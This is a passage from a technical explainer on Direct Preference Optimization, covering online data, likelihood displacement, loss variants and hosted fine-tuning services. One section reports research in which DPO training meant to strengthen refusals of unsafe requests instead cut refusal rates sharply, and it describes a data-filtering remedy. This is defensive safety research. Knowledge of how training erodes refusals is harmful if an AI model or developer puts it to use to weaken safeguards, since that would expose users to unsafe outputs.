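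Better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built a dataset from pairs written by the final online policy, which was much stronger than the SFT model. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly. Data similar to what the SFT model would write did help. This suggests that a response is most useful while it is close to what the model currently produces. With a shuffled dataset, the model trains on many responses too early or too late. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' success with slightly stale responses.

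Coverage still matters in theory. Song and colleagues proved that online RLHF doesn't need the global coverage that DPO's guarantee requires. It needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy, because its KL penalty keeps the trained policy within that limit. Tang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the theorem, because shuffling old responses into a fixed dataset doesn't limit the policy in this way.

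Another explanation is that DPO's implicit reward generalizes less well than a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On pairs from other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

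They then tested whether this affects the final model. Gemma 2B won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval before training and 10.1% after ordinary DPO. After two further rounds on fresh responses, it reached 11.1% when the DPO model's own implicit reward picked the pairs and 13.9% when a separate reward model did. In this one small model, fresh responses helped a little with the implicit reward and considerably more with the better, separate reward model.

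Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to write them. This rules out one explanation for why the implicit reward generalizes worse than a separate reward model, which is that a DPO model must be able to write good answers as well as recognize them. An implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With β at 0.1 and δ at 1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could recognize correct answers perfectly and still write one only once in 45 million.

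One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one can be extremely hard. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained with the DPO loss, never generated a valid route, although it told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than a separate reward model at 98.0%.

Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on particular words. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum over specific tokens, so training a model to prefer "Take it with food" may not raise the reward for "Have a meal first", and may even lower it. In tests with six models, implicit rewards did worse than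 separate reward models when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

Among Tang and colleagues' offline models, accuracy at ranking pairs had almost no relation to the quality of the responses. Their online models wrote better responses but ranked the dataset's pairs no better than chance. A policy evidently doesn't need to rank responses accurately to write good ones. An accurate ranker helps most when it labels the new responses, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

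### Cost, stability and speed

All this evidence concerns the quality of the final model, but the argument for DPO is that it achieves most of the improvement of reinforcement learning with much less work. Ivison and colleagues recommend PPO but acknowledge that it needs significantly more compute, though they did not measure how much. Tang and colleagues matched runs by KL divergence and did not account for compute.

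A comparison at equal cost might give a different result, because a team using DPO could spend its savings on trying more datasets. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, the best dataset beat the worst by 9.5 points, while changing the algorithm made a difference of 0.7 points. Lambert also lists fast iteration on data among DPO's main advantages. Because DPO trains on a fixed dataset, developers can change the pairs, retrain and see the effect without running a system to generate and score responses during training.

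The evidence for DPO's stability is more mixed. Reinforcement learning can perform very badly with ordinary-looking settings, as Xu and colleagues' first PPO runs show. But Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO was often unstable too, with runs that suddenly diverged. They reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer that limits the size of updates when gradients are tiny. When they trained online DPO on mathematics without ever updating the reference model, responses could become very short and performance fell.

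Semi-online training keeps some of DPO's efficiency. The copy of the model that generates responses stays fixed for several steps, so it can produce all the responses for those steps in parallel. Each training step also uses less memory than in GRPO, because it trains on only two responses per prompt instead of the whole group.

### DPO in current models

DPO remains common in open models, usually as one stage among several. Lambert's lecture describes four recent recipes:

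| Model | Released | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | On reasoning traces, after SFT |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | On reasoning traces, after SFT |
| LFM2, from Liquid AI | November 2025 | Length-normalized DPO on semi-online data, before a final stage of reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3, from Nvidia | December 2025 | In one offline stage with a second loss, on data scored by a generative reward model |

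Reasoning traces are the steps a model writes before its final answer. Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens so long responses don't dominate the margin. Nemotron 3's second loss, Binary Classifier Optimization, trains on responses labeled individually as good or bad.

Lambert gives no figures for DPO's contribution to these models. In the tests described earlier, DPO added 2.6 points to the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and online DPO added 5.5 points for the smaller Apertus model.

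Reinforcement learning is now central to training models to reason. The usual approach is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's work, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendation, notes that this reduces the need for human labels. The model can also keep attempting new problems without anyone collecting more pairs. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained this way at large scale, using GRPO, and reasons at length before answering.

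The original argument for DPO is also weaker for tasks where a program can check the answers. The program replaces the reward model, and GRPO already does without a value function. Sampling is the only large computation that DPO could still remove, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh samples were worth generating.

A checker is also harder to exploit than a reward model, and it measures correctness, which a reward model may miss. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama only on chat, with a reward model scoring the outputs, its score on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3% and also improved chat. All these runs used online DPO, so the DPO loss works with checkable rewards. Most developers have nevertheless chosen GRPO and its relatives.

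Lambert judged in 2026 that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. In this view, most large laboratories have enough engineers to use methods that can produce better models, which would explain why DPO rarely comes up in discussions of frontier models. This is a practitioner's assessment, and no controlled comparison at that scale supports it. Lambert thinks DPO works especially well in recipes like Olmo 3's, where the training data comes from many different teacher models, and may add less when the earlier training stages are cleaner.

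## How the loss can be satisfied in the wrong way

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it can keep falling while the chosen response becomes less probable. In the worked example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40. Suppose that after further training the policy gives them −47 and −60. The log-ratios are then −5 and −20, so with β at 0.1 the margin is 1.5 and the loss is about 0.201, down from 0.437 when the policy gave −41 and −45. But the chosen response is now about 148 times less probable than before training.

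Lambert shows this happening in a real training run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widens while the chosen response's log-probability drifts down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

Probabilities add up to one, so other responses gain whatever the chosen and rejected responses lose between them. These two are too improbable to matter in themselves, but the same update also changes the probabilities of many similar responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if paraphrases of the chosen response gain, and catastrophic if much worse responses gain, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

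Some decline is to be expected even when training works. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model at all. SFT on the chosen responses makes the reference model's output resemble them, so their average log-probability tends to fall too. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), one analysis concludes from this identity that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. That goes too far, because chosen responses are the winners of comparisons and not a random sample of the reference model's output. In some of Razin and colleagues' experiments, they became more probable.

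### Why similar responses cause displacement

A language model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector and the hidden embedding. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When each response is a single token, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

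Suppose the chosen response is "No", the rejected one is "Never", and their vectors differ in only one coordinate, which measures how negative a word is. "Never" has a 3 there, "No" a 2 and "Yes" a −2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves −1, so training makes the hidden embedding less negative. After it has moved by one unit, the probabilities are:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
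|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −2 | 0.700 | 0.199 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 0.250 | 0.026 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.050 | 0.775 |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now 7.6 times as probable as "Never", up from 2.8 times, but the model's most likely answer has become "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The chosen token's log-probability falls faster the more its vector overlaps with the rejected token's, and the more that other likely tokens point in the direction of the difference. They then produced the effect in real models, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They gave each model a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, then used DPO to train it on a single prompt with one-token responses. The table shows averages over ten prompts:

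| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability, before and at its lowest | Opposed or doubtful tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85, 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65, 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.03 | None |

The displacement was largest in the last row, but it was benign because the probability went mostly to variants of "Yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. It was catastrophic in the cases where the two responses meant nearly the same thing.

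Displacement does not require limited model capacity, an SFT stage, or training with many examples or long responses, although earlier work had attributed it to these factors. It appeared in training with one prompt and one-token responses, and also in models that had skipped SFT.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response and $H_l$ for the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair by its centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

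$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. The derivation makes a large simplification by treating hidden embeddings as if training could set each one freely, but the score did well when tested. The experiment ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained separately on each subset. Each subset with a higher score showed more displacement, and on the lowest-scoring subset the chosen responses became more probable. An earlier proposal for spotting risky pairs, counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not usefully predict displacement.

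### Training for refusals that reduced refusals

Two responses to a harmful request can easily be as similar as "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues started with versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The researchers used a judge model to mark refusals as preferred over answers that complied, and a reward model to choose the better response when both refused or both complied.

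DPO made the models refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. This differs from the loss of safety that is common when a model is trained to be more helpful, because every pair here that contrasted a refusal with compliance favoured the refusal.

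The refusal rate appears to have fallen because both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training then lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and compliant answers became more likely. Training on only the pairs with two refusals also reduced the refusal rate, as did training on only the pairs with two compliant answers.

To remedy this, they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which can be computed in one pass of the model over the dataset. Training on this subset raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. Training on human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models also avoided the problem.

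As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary use, since DPO often improves general instruction following. Refusals are a hard case because the lost probability can go to many compliant answers, and a moderately safe model produces many pairs of near-identical refusals.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) trace another cause of displacement, besides similarity, to the softmax function. When training lowers the probability of an unlikely token, the softmax can move probability to the model's most likely token.

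Consider four tokens whose scores can move independently. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of the rejected token also raises every other token's score, in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1:

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.896 |
| Second | 0.12 | +0.12 | 0.068 |
| Third | 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.032 |
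| Rejected | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.004 |

The rejected token started with a probability of only 0.02, so it could lose no more than that. The most probable token gains 0.096, mostly from two tokens that did not appear in the training data. If the rejected token had been the one with probability 0.80, the other three would all have gained. Ren and Sutherland call the first case the squeezing effect and argue that it is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely and the distribution is sharply peaked, as it usually is after pretraining.

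If both responses were one token long, the upward push on the chosen token would exactly cancel these side effects. Once longer responses diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the upward and downward pushes act at different positions and no longer cancel.

To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, including rephrased versions of the chosen and rejected ones. During DPO, all of these fell, while the log-probability of the model's own top choice at each position along the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves by less, from −130 to −90.

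Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. Their guess is reasonable, though eight passes is far more than most developers use. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis and finds that pushing down the probability of rejected responses makes errors grow fastest in directions where the loss is sharply curved. It proposes an optimizer that favours flatter regions.

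Ren and Sutherland propose a counterintuitive remedy, which is to train on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones during SFT. This makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts, so pushing them down during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model from the ordinary pipeline, as judged by ChatGPT. It won 69% after four passes of DPO and 67% after six. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47%, 60% and 54%.

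Their account supports using on-policy data, since a model rarely generates responses to which it assigns very low probability. But Razin and colleagues found displacement with refusal pairs that were all on-policy. Sampling from the policy reduces squeezing but makes the two responses more alike, so it can replace one cause of displacement with the other.

### Over-optimization

Training can also go on too long. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates often peak early in a run and then decline, particularly when β is small. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, the model kept getting better at ranking held-out pairs while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell.

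*Ultra-DPO* attributes this to which responses have labels. The labels make the implicit reward reliable for responses like those in the dataset, which is what held-out accuracy measures. The policy's own responses are unlabeled, and they may become less like the labeled ones as training moves the policy away from the reference model. The implicit reward can then be wrong about them, much as RLHF's reward model can be. Early in the run, while the KL divergence was still low, DPO had higher win rates than RLHF at a comparable divergence.

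### Longer responses

In Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiments with β, responses grew longer as β fell. This is partly because of the data, since judges often favour longer answers. The loss also contributes because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms in its sum.

Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The log-ratios are 15 and 5, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 1 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. DPO also lowers the probability of every token in the shorter, rejected response, including the end-of-response token, which probably explains why that token lost the most probability in those experiments.

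Longer rejected responses encourage displacement, rather than the verbosity that longer chosen responses encourage. If the rejected response is longer, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.05 produces the same margin of 1, but the chosen response loses probability. Razin and colleagues noticed that pairs with high CHES scores often had longer rejected responses. They attribute this to hidden embeddings nearly always having positive inner products, so extra tokens in the rejected response raise the score.

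### Interference between tokens

One response is often better than another because of a few tokens, but DPO trains on all the tokens after the point where the two responses diverge. *Aligning Where It Matters* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in recommendation systems, where it is easy to see. The model recommends an item by generating its identifier, a short sequence of tokens that runs from broad category to fine detail, so an early token decides most of what the user will see.

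A chosen and a rejected identifier might share their first token and differ in the next three. If the policy has moved the wrong way from the reference model on the second token, which selects the category, that token might contribute −1 to the gap between the log-ratios, while the third and fourth contribute 6 and 5. The total is 10, so with β at 0.1 the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313, even though the policy is now more likely to enter the wrong category. The larger margin also reduces the pair's weight, so the second token gets less correction.

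Li calls this interference with the margin's scale. The later tokens can also interfere with the gradient's direction, because they change the same weights as the critical token and may push them the opposite way. The proposed fix, CB-DPO, computes the loss only at the first position where the two identifiers differ. CB-DPO guarantees that the margin there grows, and it improved recommendations on two datasets of short-video viewing, KuaiRec and KuaiRand-1K.

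The rule would not transfer well to ordinary text. Two answers might first differ because one opens with "The" and the other with "A", and the mistake that matters might come two hundred tokens later. Work on general language models has found similar interference but selects tokens differently. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a few very common tokens dominate the gradient. Leaving them out of the score improved results for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B without extra compute. *ConfPO* uses the policy's confidence to select the tokens that matter and trains only on those, which also reduced over-optimization.

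A rejected response usually contains many correct tokens, so *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the weight of a rejected token when lowering its probability would work against what the chosen responses teach. It scored higher on average than DPO and stayed stable under aggressive training settings that sharply degraded DPO. These methods are based on the idea that DPO trains on too many tokens, but they differ in which ones they drop.

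### Changing the loss

Most proposed fixes change the formula. DPO's loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l))$, where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The length of a response in tokens is $|y|$. The table applies six losses to the two states of the worked example, assuming that the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 20.

| Loss | Policy gives −41 and −45 | Policy gives −47 and −60 |
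|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.201 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 | 0.225 | 0.013 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.211 | 0.068 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.044 | 1.186 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, α = 2 | 2.487 | 2.551 |

Values can be compared only within a row. DPO, its length-normalized version and SimPO all give a lower loss to the second state, in which the chosen response has become less probable.

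**IPO**, or Identity Preference Optimization, gives the gap between the log-ratios a finite target:

$$\left(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Lambert describes its aim as curbing overfitting by moving away from the Bradley-Terry model. The argument for it concerns preferences that are nearly certain. If people prefer one response with probability $p$, DPO's ideal gap is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. IPO's ideal gap is $\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$. With β at 0.1:

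| Share who prefer the chosen response | Ideal gap, DPO | Ideal gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

When all annotators prefer the same response in a pair, DPO's optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so β no longer holds the policy near the reference model. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous. In theory, RLHF's reward model should also score the preferred response infinitely higher than the rejected one, but in practice its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference model.

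IPO penalizes a gap above the target even if the chosen response is far better. It also doesn't prevent displacement. If the policy gave the two responses −50 and −53, the gap would equal the target of 5 and the loss would be zero, although the chosen response would be about 3,000 times less probable than at the start. Razin and colleagues found displacement with both IPO and DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found over-optimization with IPO, one of the related methods they tested.

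**Length-normalized DPO** divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\rho_w - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\rho_l\right)$$

In the example of the 300-token and 100-token responses, both averages are 0.05, so the margin is zero and raising every token's log-probability equally doesn't reduce the loss. Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes RRHF, a method from the same period as DPO that ranks responses by their average log-probability per token. With averaging, the loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective, whose reward and KL penalty apply to whole responses. Averaging also gives a token in a short response a stronger push than one in a long response, and it can't remove a preference for length that comes from the judge.

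**SimPO** also averages over tokens, but drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to win by a fixed amount γ:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

DPO scores an output by how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. SimPO uses only the policy's own probabilities, which saves the memory or computation that the reference model needs. But its loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so only a low learning rate and a short run limit how far the policy moves. SimPO also has two settings to tune, β and γ.

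**ORPO** combines SFT and preference training in one stage, again with no reference model. Let $p(y)$ be the response's average probability per token, calculated as $e$ to the power of its average log-probability. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is ordinary SFT on the chosen response, and the second raises the odds of that response relative to the rejected one. ORPO removes a training stage, and its SFT term directly counteracts displacement. But ORPO makes imitation the main part of training, so the chosen responses have to be good enough to copy.

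**A likelihood term** adds the same SFT loss to DPO and keeps the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Adding a likelihood term to the loss also dates from DPO's first months. Liu and colleagues describe SLiC-HF, which penalizes the model unless the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set amount, and adds a term that trains the model to imitate a given response. That response can come from the SFT data instead of from the pair.

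In the worked example, the second state still has the lower loss if α is below about 1.6. With α at 2 and the policy in that state, the coefficient pushing the chosen response up is almost four times the one pushing the rejected response down, whereas in ordinary DPO the two are equal. The new term also keeps acting after DPO's own weight has become small.

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more. The SFT term also conflicts with one of DPO's more useful properties, which is that models can improve by learning from pairs whose chosen responses are no better than their own. Geng and colleagues observed this improvement in their experiments, while SFT on the same chosen responses made the models worse. A strong SFT term would bring back some of that harm. mDPO, covered in a later section, uses a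 different anchor for the chosen response in models that read images.

### Whether the variants beat well-tuned DPO

Little evidence shows that any of these losses reliably beats DPO with a well-tuned β and learning rate. For example, ORPO's lead over Zephyr disappeared once Liu, Liu and Cohan tuned β. That doesn't prove DPO is better than ORPO, since more tuning might have helped ORPO too.

A fair test would start every method from the same SFT model, give each the same pairs and the same number of tuning runs, and compare checkpoints from throughout training. It would also control for length, because a loss can score well with a judge by making answers longer without making them better. Researchers who propose a new loss have an incentive to tune it more carefully than the baseline.

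Some variants may be worth using even if their best results are no better. *GAW-PO* still worked under settings that made DPO deteriorate, and a method that works over a wider range of settings needs fewer training runs to tune. ORPO and SimPO use less memory than DPO. For displacement, it may be better to check the pairs before changing the loss, since Razin and colleagues got their largest improvement by removing pairs whose responses were too similar.

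## What "text only" refers to

"Text only" describes the experiments in the 2023 DPO paper and, as of November 2026, OpenAI's hosted DPO service. The method itself is not limited to text, because no step of its derivation requires text outputs.

Rafailov and colleagues never presented text as a limit of DPO. They ended the paper's list of questions for future work by noting that DPO has many possible applications beyond training language models on human preferences, including generative models in other modalities, such as images or speech.

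### OpenAI's DPO service

OpenAI (2024) launched its service that December under the name Preference Fine-Tuning. At first it worked with one version of GPT-4o, at the same price per training token as SFT. An early customer, Rogo AI, was building an assistant for financial analysts that splits complex questions into simpler ones. SFT had worked poorly on questions unlike those in the training data. With DPO, accuracy on Rogo's own benchmark rose from 75% to over 80%. OpenAI extended the service to the GPT-4.1 models in June 2025 (discussed in the developer forum thread *Fine-tune the GPT-4.1 family using direct preference optimization*, 2025).

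Customers upload a file with one preference pair per line. According to OpenAI's guide, each line contains an `input`, a `preferred_output` and a `non_preferred_output`. The input contains the user's message and can list software tools that the model may call. In OpenAI's example, the user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred output gives a short forecast with high and low temperatures, while the other output only remarks that it is not particularly cold. Each line stores the input once, so both outputs answer the same prompt.

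For DPO, OpenAI trains only on one-turn conversations, and each of the two outputs has to be the last assistant message. A pair therefore can't show the difference between two ways of handling a longer exchange.

Customers can set β anywhere from 0 to 2 or let the platform choose a value. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (June 2025) recommends starting at around 1, but its sample code sets β to 0.1, a much more common choice. A larger β generally keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so following the written advice will probably change the model much less than copying the code.

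OpenAI also advises customers to run SFT on some or all of the preferred responses before DPO. After SFT, the model is already more likely to produce good responses, so DPO needs to change it less.

After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 safety categories, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed.

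### Images for imitation but not for comparison

In November 2026, OpenAI's guide still described DPO as "currently only supported for text inputs and outputs". Only the limit on inputs was specific to DPO, since OpenAI's SFT service didn't accept images as outputs either.

OpenAI had offered fine-tuning with images since October 1, 2024, more than two months before it launched DPO. The sample record in OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) contains a photo of a cheese, a question about what it is, and the answer "Danbo". Grab, a delivery and ride-hailing company, used only 100 examples to teach GPT-4o to read street images, and reported improvements of 20% in counting lanes and 13% in locating speed limit signs.

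OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, an undated guide, describes training with images as a subset of SFT, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A customer could therefore train GPT-4o to answer "Danbo" when shown the photo, but could not give it the same photo with "Danbo" as the chosen answer and "Gouda" as the rejected one. Replacing the photo with a written description would have satisfied the format and might have been enough to teach a style of answer, but it could not have taught the model to tell the two cheeses apart by sight.

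OpenAI doesn't appear to have given a reason for the limit. Its DPO guide, launch announcement and 2025 comparison of fine-tuning methods don't include one. Developers had noticed the limit by June 2025, when the forum had a thread titled "Can you vision finetune 4o with DPO?"

Any explanation is therefore inference, but a technical obstacle seems unlikely. OpenAI first offered image fine-tuning and DPO on the same version of GPT-4o, which could already read images. SFT on a question about a photo requires computing the log-probability of the answer given the photo and the question. DPO needs the same quantity for two answers, under both the model being trained and the reference model. OpenAI already screened training images, excluding any that showed people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs.

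A more likely explanation is that OpenAI added image support to one training method at a time and never reached DPO, perhaps because few customers wanted it. In a forum post consistent with this, *RL Finetuning with Text + Image Data*, a developer reports that OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service rejected a training file because it contained images, even though OpenAI's documentation listed images as allowed. This is weak evidence because it is a single, undated report about a different method.

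Compute may have played a part too. For each pair, the policy and the reference model both process the prompt with each response, which makes four passes over the prompt and its images, compared with one in SFT. But OpenAI offered DPO on text, which also takes four passes.

### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform in stages, which OpenAI lists on its page of retired models and features:

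| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't create new training jobs |
| October 23, 2026 | GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions shut down |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can't create new training jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

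A GPT-4.1 model that a customer trains just before the January 6 deadline will therefore be available for little more than a week. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI said in its email to developers about the closure that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, which makes much fine-tuning unnecessary. This is a reason to end fine-tuning altogether, but it does not explain why DPO was limited to text.

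As of early December 2026, OpenAI's service has stopped taking new users and will offer training for only about another month. OpenAI has announced no plan to add images to DPO and would have little reason to do so now, although "currently" usually suggests that a limit may be lifted.

Some customers may be able to keep training OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud platform, Foundry. In February, davevoutila (2026) said on Microsoft's blog, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that existing customers could continue to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini there. Microsoft lists DPO as an option for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4o mini.

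### Other hosted services

Several other companies offer DPO as a service, and most accept images in the prompt. The table is based on Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Amazon's guide to DPO for its Nova models, Together AI's *Vision fine-tuning*, and guides from Fireworks AI and Alibaba Cloud.

| Service | Inputs for DPO | Outputs for DPO | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
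| OpenAI | Text | Text | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Text; images unclear | Text | Undated, but no earlier than August 2025 |
| Amazon, Nova Micro | Text | Text | Undated |
| Amazon, Nova Lite and Pro | Text and images | Text | Undated |
| Together AI | Text and images | Text | October 2026 |
| Fireworks AI | Text and images | Text | Undated |
| Alibaba Cloud | Text and images | Text | Undated |

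Microsoft's entry is unclear because its documentation lists methods and modalities separately for each model. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the methods are SFT and DPO, and the modality is "text and vision to text". That could mean both methods accept images or only SFT does. Microsoft's overview of fine-tuning has the same ambiguity. Microsoft's *Direct preference optimization (preview)* uses the same three-part record as OpenAI, gives only text examples and doesn't mention images. These are OpenAI's models with OpenAI's data format, so the same limit probably applies, but Microsoft does not state it.

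For DPO, Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro accept up to ten images per block of content but no video, and the two candidate responses must be text. Unlike OpenAI, Amazon allows earlier turns in the conversation, as long as the pair comes at the end. It restricts β to between 0.001 and 0.5, recommends starting at 0.1, and suggests at least 1,000 pairs.

Together AI uses the same three field names as OpenAI but lets user messages contain images. Its example asks how many oranges are in a pictured bowl, with "at least 7" as the preferred answer and "11" as the other. By default, training changes only the language part of the model and leaves the image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, unchanged. Customers can train the encoder too, but Together AI considers this rarely necessary unless the images are very different from those in the model's original training data. Its general DPO page,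 as of November 2026, requires each output to be exactly one assistant message.

DPO training that accepts images may not teach a model to use them. In Amazon's sample pair, the prompt asks for a description of an image, the preferred response is a placeholder for a detailed description, and the other is "This is a picture." A model could learn to prefer longer descriptions from such pairs without using the images. It would have to use them to learn from many pairs like Together AI's, where the right number changes from picture to picture.

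### Open-source libraries

Open-source training libraries also support images. Tunix's undated tutorial, *Fine-tuning a Vision Language Model (VLM) using DPO*, shows how to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on preference pairs with images in the prompt, updating only adapters.

Hugging Face's TRL library includes a DPO trainer. The undated *Vision Language Model Alignment in TRL* notes that the library's developers had already shown how to use SFT and DPO with vision-language models, which read images and text and write text. The developers then added support for several other methods, including online DPO.

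These libraries require access to the model's weights. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so its customers couldn't add image support themselves. Anyone with an open vision-language model and enough computing power can train it on image questions with DPO.

Fireworks AI lists three differences between training with images and training with text alone, and the DPO loss is not among them. With images, the developer chooses a configuration made for a vision-language model, replaces the text tokenizer with a processor that also handles images, and writes each message as a list of text and image items instead of a single string.

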